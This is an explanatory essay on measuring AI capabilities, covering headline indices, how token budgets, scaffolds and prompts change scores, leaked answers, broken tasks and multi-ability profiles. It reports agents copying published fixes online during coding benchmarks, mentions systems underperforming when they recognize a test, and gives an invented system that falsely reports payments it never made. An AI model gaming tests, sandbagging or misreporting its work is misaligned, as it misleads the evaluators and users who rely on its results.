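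If regulators capped Epoch's index at 162, they could not be confident whether Claude Fable 5 was over or under the cap, because the model's score has a margin of error that spans more than five months of progress. An unchanged model could also cross the cap when Epoch recalculates the index. Regulators would have to commit to one version of the index and decide in advance how to treat borderline cases. If crossing the cap only required a developer to run further tests, regulators could set it low and accept some false alarms.

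### Which decisions a headline score can support

A headline score is most useful when the gap between two systems is large compared with how uneven their abilities are. Suppose each system's score on a particular skill equals its headline score plus a separate strength or weakness, which varies independently with a standard deviation of 5 points. A system with a headline lead of 2 points then has a 61 percent chance of being better at the skill, and one with a lead of 10 points has a 92 percent chance. A buyer can therefore reasonably use headline scores to rule out systems that are far behind, but should test the remaining ones on the work it needs done.

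The score is also reasonable for deciding how much to spend on preparing for more capable systems, since that decision depends on progress across many kinds of work. A government could use it to decide which new models to examine first. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic used its version of Epoch's index in a similar way, to track the pace of progress in its safety evaluations of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

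A high headline score is not enough to justify releasing an AI system or letting it work unsupervised. The release decision may depend on a single dangerous ability, which even a low-scoring system could have. Whether the system should work unsupervised depends on how often it fails at the job, whether anyone would notice, and how much damage a failure would do. An error rate of 3 percent may be acceptable when an agent drafts code for an engineer to review, but not when its job is to delete files from a company's only backup.

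## How far does an AI system's score depend on how it was tested?

Binet saw children's results shift with fear, inattention and practice, and the children were also growing up. An AI system's weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust in training, stay exactly the same from one test to the next. But evaluators can't test the weights in isolation. They also have to choose a prompt, software and a budget, and these choices can change a score by more than the gap between competing systems.

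### What is fixed in an AI system

Only further training changes a model's weights, and the result is strictly a new system, even if the developer keeps the old name. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, received two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on computer networks. A score for "Claude Mythos Preview" is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator states which version was tested.

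The evaluator sets the testing conditions, including the prompt, how much the system may reason and how many attempts it gets. Long tasks also require agent software, which researchers call a scaffold or harness, to pass the model's commands to a computer, return the results and decide when to stop. During a run, the system can use what it has already read or tried, but none of this carries over to the next run.

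Scores vary even when the conditions stay the same, because models usually choose their words partly at random. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of three models on a coding benchmark. A score based on one run per task could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run. Scores on small tests vary more. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), one system solved 11 of 15 customer-service tasks the first time and 13 in an identical rerun. The largest difference between two scaffolds in the same experiment was four tasks, only twice the difference between those two identical runs.

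### Reasoning budget

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a system may use on each task. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than usual on some benchmarks, using the same agent software throughout.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
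|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. Part of the gain came from extra attempts, since a system could keep submitting answers and got credit for its best one. In half the runs, it also learned whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 points without it.

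Results on the two software benchmarks improved little because evaluators already allow large token budgets for them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on them by about 25 percent. On HealthBench, every model's score leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that a larger budget helps most when a system can check its own work, such as by running a program.

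Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI found that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first and shortens the system's measured time horizon. On AISI's hacking tasks, one recent model had an 80 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person about 40 minutes when the limit was 2.5 million tokens. With a limit of 50 million, it had the same chance on tasks that take about four hours.

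### Agent software and tools

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected cases in which the model stayed the same and the agent software, or scaffold, changed. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the tasks with a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent with Anthropic's Claude Code. On a smaller programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent with a scaffold designed for programming and 34 percent with a general-purpose one. A single search tool that raised SWE-Bench Pro scores by about two points was enough to reverse the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

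Zhang and colleagues argue that when leading models are close in ability, the scaffold often matters more than the model. But they drew many of their examples from published reports of large changes, and some controlled experiments have found smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly available models on 642 programming tasks, with three scaffolds each. The gap between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The choice of model accounted for about nine times as much of the variation in success as the choice of scaffold.

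The differences were small partly because most of the tasks were easy for these models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96 percent or more with every scaffold, so a better scaffold could add little. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved 45 with two of the scaffolds and 41 with the third, while Inkling solved between 21 and 32, depending on the scaffold. All three scaffolds were also suited to programming, unlike the general-purpose one that halved Sonnet 4.5's score.

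A scaffold can also change how many tokens a model uses without changing its score much. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models with three scaffolds on 50 tasks. For each model, the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, and most of these differences could be due to chance. The number of tokens used per solved task differed about fortyfold, although the scaffolds may not all count tokens in the same way.

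How much scaffolds affect a ranking depends on whether it ranks models alone or whole systems, each a particular combination of model and scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated the reliability of both kinds of ranking on nine benchmarks. For whole systems, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. For models alone, it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, because some models did better with one scaffold and some with another. The figures for models are rough because six of the nine benchmarks had results from only two scaffolds.

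Adding tasks does little to fix this. Suppose the real differences between models have a variance of 1, and the advantages that particular models get from particular scaffolds also have a variance of 1. If every model uses the same scaffold, the reliability of the model ranking cannot exceed 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, however many tasks the models attempt. If the evaluator averages scores over four scaffolds, the second variance falls to a quarter and the limit rises to 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Hardy and colleagues calculated that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10.

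### Prompt wording and computing resources

The wording of a prompt seems to matter less for today's reasoning models, at least on simple tests. Organizations use different prompts for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Some prompts ask the model to think step by step, while others ask only for the letter of the answer. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes testing OpenAI's gpt-oss model with several prompts and randomness settings. The model's average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, but scores varied by about this much when Epoch repeated the test without changing anything.

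Prompts can matter more when the task is less clearly defined. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) discusses a 2024 study that compared a language model's diagnoses with those of physicians, some of whom could use the model. The researchers spent considerable time refining the prompt for the model working alone, while those physicians wrote their own in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that the study compared good prompts with poor ones. This may be right, but the prompt was not the only difference, because the physicians also had to decide what to do with the model's answers.

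The computer that runs the agent's commands can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment that tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and varied only the computing resources for each task. The model scored 6 points higher with no resource limit than with the strictest limit. Increasing resources up to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes, usually on tasks the model would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the model could solve some tasks using methods that had previously needed too much memory.

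A model's score can even depend on how evaluators connect to it. Evaluators usually send questions to a model over the internet, through the developer or another company that runs it. Epoch AI found that some companies cut answers short or returned empty ones. The developer MiniMax reported that scores on a customer-service benchmark differed by 23 points between its own interface and a widely used standard one.

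### Repeated attempts

Suppose a system has a 40 percent chance of solving a task on each independent try. The chance that it fails all five of five tries is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 92 percent. The chance that it succeeds on all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. An evaluator could truthfully report 92, 40 or 1 percent for the same system.

The highest figure is useful to a programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works, and to someone defending a network against a hacker who has to get in only once. The lowest figure matters more to a company that wants to run the task every working day without supervision.

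These figures assume that the system has the same chance on every task. But it could also average 40 percent by always solving four tasks out of ten and never solving the other six. Its score would then be 40 percent whether a task required one success in several attempts or success on every attempt. Most real systems are somewhere in between. On the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam (a different benchmark from Humanity's Last Exam), the five best models each solved every group of related questions at least once in several tries, but none solved them all consistently.

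Extra attempts also use tokens that could have gone into a longer first attempt. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. With ten attempts, the average success rate rose from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent on FrontierMath. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one, probably because a tenth of the budget was too little for the hardest problems.

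### Leaked questions and answers

A system may also score well because it memorized the answers during training. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, which can include a benchmark's questions and solutions. Changing the testing conditions will not remove memorized answers from a model's weights.

An evaluator with access to the training data can search it for the test questions. Outsiders usually can't, so they look for signs of memorization in the scores. They can compare results on published and unpublished questions, as with o3's two IQ tests, or on tasks written before and after the training data ends. They can also withhold information the model should need. If a model can name the faulty file in a software project from a bug report alone, without seeing the code, it may have seen the project in training. None of these signs is conclusive, since unpublished questions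 may be harder and some file names are easy to guess.

An agent with internet access can also find answers during the test. The programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from public projects, so the original fixes are online. Dan and colleagues report that a leading model copied the published solution on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the site that hosted the solutions, the model solved only 237 of those 351 tasks.

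Cursor, a company that makes programming software, found the same problem by having an AI agent read the records of test runs. In 63 percent of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix rather than working it out. After Cursor restricted internet access and hid the projects' histories, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. The looked-up fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, so a fall of only 14 points suggests that the model could solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix.

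Some of the remaining successes may come from memory. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the internet doesn't stop models from recalling fixes they saw in training, and all the fixes in their benchmark are older than the models. Blocking access can also lower a score unfairly, because programmers normally use the internet to read documentation.

A system may also behave differently when it recognizes a test or has a reason to underperform.

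### When a low score is the test's fault

Binet had examiners record why a child failed. AI evaluators need a similar record, because a system can fail when its budget runs out, when the computer crashes or when the test is wrong.

In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the system had to write code that lists the applications on a Mac. Dan and colleagues explain that if an application's name was unreadable, the code was supposed to use its folder's name. Two set-ups followed this instruction and returned "Sample.app," but the hidden test accepted only "Sample." After the researchers added this requirement to the instructions, all five systems they tried solved the task.

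Such faults were common in this benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks in its own benchmark, and afterward at least one system could solve every task. Snorkel AI, which helped with the revision, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code scored 12.1 points higher on the repaired version. Someone who saw only the two scores might think the model had improved.

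### What Binet could not do with a child

Evaluators can separate the effects of testing conditions much better than Binet could. Jeanjean's pupils did better on their second examination partly because they remembered the first. A model whose weights haven't changed retains nothing from an earlier run unless the evaluator supplies a record of it. Boredom may also explain some of the drop in the letter-crossing experiment, but an evaluator can run two conditions at the same time on identical copies of a model, without boredom or fatigue affecting either.

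This also makes much larger experiments possible than could be done with children, who would remember some of an examination if they repeated it with a different examiner. To compare their three scaffolds, Dan and colleagues ran each model on the same 642 tasks three times, once with each scaffold, for a total of 5,778 runs.

Even with better control of test conditions, an AI system's score depends on both the model's weights and its set-up. Binet and Simon similarly thought that when an inattentive child worked beside an experimenter, the experimenter was partly responsible for the result. The score can change while the weights stay fixed, so a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability until evaluators have tried other reasonable conditions.

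### Do standard conditions solve the problem?

A good way to compare models is to test them all in the same way. If they all get the same prompt, scaffold, tools and budget, differences between their scores can't come from differences in these conditions. Otherwise, a lead of a few points may only mean that one developer used better software.

A score obtained with a standard scaffold does not measure what a model can do under other conditions. Zhang and colleagues report that six leading models scored between 41.0 and 45.9 percent on SWE-Bench Pro with the standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, 45.9 percent, and scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code. A company that plans to use Claude Code will want the second result. Epoch AI therefore recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and the leading commercial products to find out how much the best systems can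 do.

The same test conditions may also suit one model better than another. Anthropic describes a statistics task on which some models start by installing a large set of programming tools. Under a tight memory limit, these models run out of memory before writing any of the solution, while models that write the necessary mathematics from scratch can succeed. Under a generous limit, the first approach works too, so the choice of memory limit can determine which model looks better.

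A fixed standard can affect estimates of how fast AI is advancing. AISI normally limits its hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens per task to make results comparable. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate time horizons. But newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens.

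AISI estimated the horizon of the best models at about 14 hours with the larger limit and about two hours with the smaller one. It estimates that the longest task in this set takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. The tests still show that the smaller limit hid a large difference, but the tasks are too short to measure its exact size.

### Why a curve says more than a point

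Instead of choosing one budget, an evaluator can test a system at several and plot its score against the number of tokens. Suppose two systems get these invented results:

| Tokens per task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40% | 20% |
| 1 million | 50% | 50% |
| 10 million | 52% | 70% |

An evaluator who used only the middle budget would report a tie. The full results show that A is better for small token budgets and B is better for large ones. A has almost stopped improving, while B might score even higher with 100 million tokens. If a system's score is still rising at the largest budget tested, that score is only a lower bound on what the system can do.

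McFadyen and colleagues measure how steeply a system's score is still rising with its token budget by comparing the score at the maximum budget with the score at half that budget. If a system scores 64 percent with 5 million tokens and 67 percent with 10 million, it has gained 3 points from a doubling. Dividing 3 by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.3, gives a slope of 10 points for every tenfold increase in the budget. They treat a curve as nearly flat when its slope is below 1. On Terminal-Bench, all six models had slopes above 1 at 10 million tokens, so none had clearly reached its limit.

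Some abilities appear only when models have a large token budget. One of AISI's simulated network attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million would have suggested that no model could complete it at all.

A curve that flattens can be misleading too. On the same simulated attack, McFadyen and colleagues found that the curves of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview both leveled off, but for different reasons. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability at a low score, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. On several other benchmarks, most unsuccessful runs ended early because the software stopped the model after it kept submitting equivalent answers. Different software might have prompted it to try another approach, so the curve,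 like a single score, depends on the set-up as well as the model.

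## What should evaluators report beside or instead of one score?

Repeatedly testing an AI system on several abilities and at several budgets produces dozens of numbers. An average would hide most of what the tests found, but few readers could use the full list. Several groups have proposed a compromise, usually a profile of about ten to twenty abilities. They disagree about which abilities to include, how to score them and whether to add up the scores.

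### Rating the tasks first

The simplest profile gives the share of tasks a system completes in each field, but a low share may only mean that the tasks were hard. *How Are Subscores Reported* gives an example from educational testing in which someone who answers only 35 percent of the questions in one category correctly is at the 48th percentile, close to the middle.

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels," rates the tasks before scoring the systems. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes its 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. A rating of 0 means the task makes no demand on that scale, and the top rating is "5 or above." On the scales for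 academic knowledge, level 1 corresponds to elementary school, level 3 to high school and level 5 to graduate study.

Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and had the language model GPT-4o rate each one on every scale. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on the levels. GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs well, averaging 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement.

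A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on other scales are no higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62 percent of the relevant questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that adding many copies of the hardest questions would push this percentage below 40 but leave the ability at 4.3. The ability also stays the same when evaluators test other models, unlike a value on Epoch's index. But written descriptions of levels don't make the steps between them equal, so the step from high school to undergraduate knowledge may differ in size from the next one.

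The ratings also show which abilities existing benchmarks require. A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning makes considerable demands on several other abilities too. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports that the same model can score above 90 percent on an easy reasoning benchmark and below 15 percent on a hard one. Someone who saw only one of these scores could conclude that the model reasons very well or hardly at all.

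### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models. For each model, they trained a statistical predictor to estimate whether it would answer a question correctly, based on 19 ratings of the question. One of the ratings was for how hard the answer is to guess.

A predictor's score is how often it gives a question the model got right a higher chance of success than a question the model got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. In the supplement to the paper's 2026 *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues also tried predicting success from a single rating of each question's overall difficulty.

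| What the predictor had not seen before | All the ratings | One difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Microsoft describes the method as about 88 percent accurate on new tasks. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's score of 0.88 on this measure for familiar tasks, and it is not the share of predictions that were correct.

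The full set of ratings did better every time, but its lead over a single rating fell from 0.11 to 0.05 when the whole benchmark was new. A buyer most needs to predict performance on new kinds of work, so this is a modest gain from using 18 scales. On new benchmarks, six of the 19 ratings scored 0.74, nearly as well as all 19 together. The ADeLe Team thinks the initial choice of abilities matters little, provided researchers then check which ones predict success.

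### A worked prediction

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a system that has four abilities and a task that makes four demands. The last column gives the chance of success based on each ability alone, calculated with a formula from the supplement, 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − demand)).

| | Ability | Demand | Difference | Chance on this ability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | +1 | 73% |
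| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| Third | 4 | 1 | +3 | 95% |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | +2 | 88% |

Zhou and colleagues predict that the system will fail because its second ability is two levels too low for the task, even though its abilities average 2.25 and the task's demands average only 1.25. Evaluators can also use the profile to explain the failure. Raising the third ability would not help, but an easier version of the task might.

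Turning the profile into a probability is harder. One simple method in the supplement takes the geometric mean of the four separate chances, which is the fourth root of their product. Leaving aside lucky guesses, this gives (0.73 × 0.12 × 0.95 × 0.88)^¼, or about 52 percent. If the task needs all four abilities and they fail independently, the chance of success is the product, about 7 percent. The geometric mean is still an average, so the three strong abilities partly hide the weak one.

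This method ranked questions by difficulty reasonably well for each model, but its probabilities were off by about 21 percentage points on average. The trained predictors were off by about one point on familiar tasks. They learn from a model's past results how much each shortage matters, so an evaluator needs a large set of rated questions and the model's answers to train them.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis of 21 models, describes other weaknesses of ADeLe. The questions are text-only, the models could not use tools, and Anthropic's Claude models are missing. No question is rated above 5, so evaluators have to judge the best models on questions well within their reach.

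The analysis also describes a flaw in ADeLe that particularly affects systems with uneven abilities. Suppose a system has an ability of 6 in formal science, such as mathematics, but only 1 in natural science. It fails a question rated 4 for formal science and 3 for natural science because it lacks the natural science. ADeLe counts this as a failure in formal science, where the demand is highest, and leaves the question out when it estimates natural science. The failure therefore lowers the estimate of the system's stronger ability without changing the estimate of its weaker one.

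### Ten human abilities and one percentage

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten domains, give each up to ten points and add up the results, so that 100 percent means AGI. They published these profiles of two OpenAI models:

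| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

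The total is easy to quote and shows that GPT-5 was much more capable overall. The profile shows that 17 of the 30 points came from reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, and another ten from images and sound. The model gained nothing in storing new memories, an ability a person would need in order to learn a job over several months. GPT-5 already had full marks in two of the domains that had improved most, so another 30 points would bring a different mix of improvements, which someone who saw only the total might not expect.

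Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to reward breadth. The weights don't affect a score of 100 percent, which requires full marks in every domain, but they do affect lower scores. If storing memories counted for 20 percent of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 51 percent instead of 57. If the rule multiplied the domain scores instead of adding them, both models would score zero. With equal weights, a system that could store no memories could still score 90 percent. So a score of 57 percent does not mean that GPT-5 was 57 percent of the way to AGI.

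*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism. It credits Hendrycks and colleagues with taking their domains from a theory they cannot revise to suit a verdict about AI. But they still had to choose the weights, the rule for combining domains, and how to treat memory and different kinds of input.

Choosing the tests also requires judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but do not supply a fixed set of questions, and they expect people to assess systems by hand with the best tests available. Evaluators can therefore replace a test that has become too easy, but two evaluators could give the same system different scores.

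### Expert ratings and human percentiles

In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published nine scales of AI ability for policymakers. They cover language, creativity, problem solving, social skills, vision, handling objects, robotics, learning and memory, and critical thinking together with metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking). Each scale has five levels, with the abilities that are hardest for AI at the top. Thirty-two experts wrote the chapters of the technical report, and another 25 reviewed them.

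Each level describes in words what systems can do "accurately and consistently," as the OECD puts it, so a system that succeeds only now and then should not earn the level. A minister can understand this more easily than a value of 150 on an index. But experts assign the levels without running every system through a common set of tests, so nobody can calculate an error range or use a level to predict success on a particular task. The OECD (2025) presents the scales as a beta version and says the experts finished their ratings in November 2024. After two years of rapid progress, the ratings are out of date, though the scales may still be useful.

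The OECD has since compared AI capabilities with what occupations require. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support has the smallest total gap, and that the OECD does not intend the measure to forecast job losses. To rank occupations, the OECD had to combine the separate gaps into one index again.

Google DeepMind's own framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

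They would give AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a high school education the same private tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The profile would show what percentage of people a system outperforms on each faculty. This would avoid a problem with the published IQs of language models, which were calculated without a comparable group of people doing the same tasks. The comparison would not show that a task draws on the same ability in a machine as in a person.

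Burnell and colleagues treat a score above the human median on all ten faculties as an important pattern. They describe such a system as matching at least half of the people in the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people would score above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do so. If every pair correlated at 0.5, about one in eleven would.

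The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems because many of the necessary tests do not exist. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a DeepMind contest to fill these gaps. Burnell and colleagues also warn that a cognitive profile cannot replace testing the system on the work it will do.

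### When a profile is worse than a total

These proposals contain 18, ten, nine and ten abilities, and no two lists match. Lists can differ even within a single project: *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025) lists ten OECD indicators, the tenth being consciousness, while the main report has nine. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues reached ten domains by leaving out six physical or sensory abilities from a list of 16. They left these out because they wanted to measure the mind and not the body. A company that makes robots would have kept some of them, and its systems would have had different profiles.

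Categories that suit people may also be wrong for AI. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed "not very insightful" for AI systems, yet these two domains make up a fifth of the AGI score. A person's speed on simple tasks may reveal something about their mind, but Burnell and colleagues note that an AI system's speed also depends on the hardware and the network.

Evaluators have to choose some categories by judgment, because factor analysis can't find them all. It finds only abilities on which the tested systems differ, so the ADeLe Team points out that it will miss an ability that every system has or that every system lacks. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storing memories. A factor analysis of models like these could not have found that ability, although its absence matters to anyone who wants an assistant that learns. Evaluators should explain why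 a user would care about each category they choose.

Noise is a more practical problem. Suppose a system succeeds at 70 percent of tasks in each of ten domains, and an evaluator tests it on 20 tasks per domain. Chance alone gives each result a standard deviation of about 10 points. The best and worst of the ten results will typically be about 30 points apart, and a reader will see strengths and weaknesses that don't exist. The average over all 200 tasks has a standard deviation of about 3 points.

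### Haberman's test for a subscore

Educational testers have the same problem when they report separate results, or subscores, for parts of an examination. In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2005) proposed guidelines for deciding whether a subscore is worth reporting, based on whether the observed subscore or the total score better estimates the true subscore. The true subscore is the average a test-taker would get over an unlimited number of similar tasks. If the total gives the better estimate, the subscore should not be reported alone.

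The total can win because it contains many more tasks, so chance affects it less. Its disadvantage is that it also covers other abilities. The comparison needs three numbers, which an evaluator can estimate from the results of many systems. Suppose they are these:

- The programming subscore has a reliability of 0.60.
- The true programming subscore and the true total correlate at 0.90.
- The total has a reliability of 0.92.

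The observed subscore accounts for a share of the variation in true subscores equal to its reliability, 0.60. The total accounts for a share equal to the square of the correlation times the total's own reliability, which is 0.90² × 0.92, or about 0.75. Someone comparing systems' programming ability would therefore learn more from the total than from the programming result. NCME's *Module 38 Subscores III Predicting Subscore Value* (2025), a teaching module on educational measurement, divides the subscore's share by the total's. A subscore adds value only if this ratio is above 1, and here it is about 0.8.

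The evaluator could double the number of programming tasks, which would raise the subscore's reliability to 0.75, about level with the total. Without the extra tasks, and with the same reliabilities, a subscore would also pass if it measured a more distinct ability, one whose true correlation with the total is below about 0.81. Haberman also considered estimates that combine the subscore and the total, which can preserve some of the information in a short test.

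Whether a subscore is worth reporting beside the total depends on which models are compared. In a sample that mixes old and new models, almost all abilities improve together, so the total predicts each one well. Among models of the same generation, the programming subscore might have a reliability of 0.50 and the total a reliability of 0.80, with a correlation of only 0.60 between their true scores. The total would then account for 0.60² × 0.80, or 29 percent, of the variation in true programming scores, while the subscore would account for 50 percent. The programming subscore could therefore help someone choose a model this month even if it added little to the total as a measure of progress since 2023.

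Evaluators should report the score for a dangerous ability separately, even if it fails Haberman's criterion, because the total score can miss a single important exception. If the ability test is too noisy, they should make it longer.

### A sample report

Suppose a company's finance department is considering an invented system called Juniper 3. An evaluator runs it five times on each of 1,050 tasks and reports these results:

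| Kind of work | Tasks | Success on first run (95% range) | Right in all / some / none of five runs | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | 300 | 91% (88–94) | 82 / 14 / 4% | whether to let it sort invoices |
| Programming | 300 | 84% (80–88) | 66 / 28 / 6% | whether engineers should use it for first drafts |
| Reading charts | 300 | 62% (57–67) | 38 / 40 / 22% | whether to buy another system for charts |
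| Office tasks with several steps | 150 | 58% (50–66) | 31 / 47 / 22% | whether it can work unsupervised |

The rest of the report covers the headline score, the conditions and the failures:

| Entry | Result | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Headline score | 77 (75–80); documents count for 40%, the other three for 20% each | whether to put the system on a shortlist |
| Version | model released November 3, 2026, with the developer's own agent software | whether to test again after an update |
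| Conditions | one attempt per run, 2 million tokens, no internet, no human help | whether the results apply to the company's own set-up |
| Other budgets, office tasks | 51% with 500,000 tokens, 66% with 8 million | whether to pay for longer runs |
| Known failures | misreads stacked bar charts; in 9 of 150 office tasks, reported a payment that it had not made | which work a person must do or check |
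| Not tested | languages other than English; dangerous abilities | which decisions need other evidence |

The report gives the weights, so the company can replace them with its own. With equal weights, the headline score would be 74. A rival that scores 76 on the original weights might therefore be the better choice for a department that works mostly with charts.

The company can use the column on repeated runs to decide how to handle errors. When a system gets a task right in some runs, running it again and checking the answers may be enough. The 22 percent of chart tasks that Juniper 3 never got right need a person or another system.

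The 150 office tasks include 25 with spreadsheets. The report doesn't list a separate spreadsheet score because that subscore failed Haberman's test when the evaluator compared Juniper 3 with other current systems. The ranges in the report account only for chance in the choice of tasks and in the system's answers. They don't cover the possibility that the chart tasks partly test something else, such as arithmetic. Burnell and colleagues list that possibility as a separate source of uncertainty.

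For this company, the most important result may be the nine false reports of payment. They barely affect the headline score, because it counts them the same as tasks the system openly failed to finish. But a false report doesn't prompt anyone to make the missing payment, as an open failure would. At a rate of nine in 150, 1,000 such tasks would produce about 60 false reports, though with so few tasks tested, the true number could be from about 30 to 110. The company could reasonably let Juniper 3 sort invoices while a clerk checks a sample, but it should not let the system make payments until there is a way to catch these errors.
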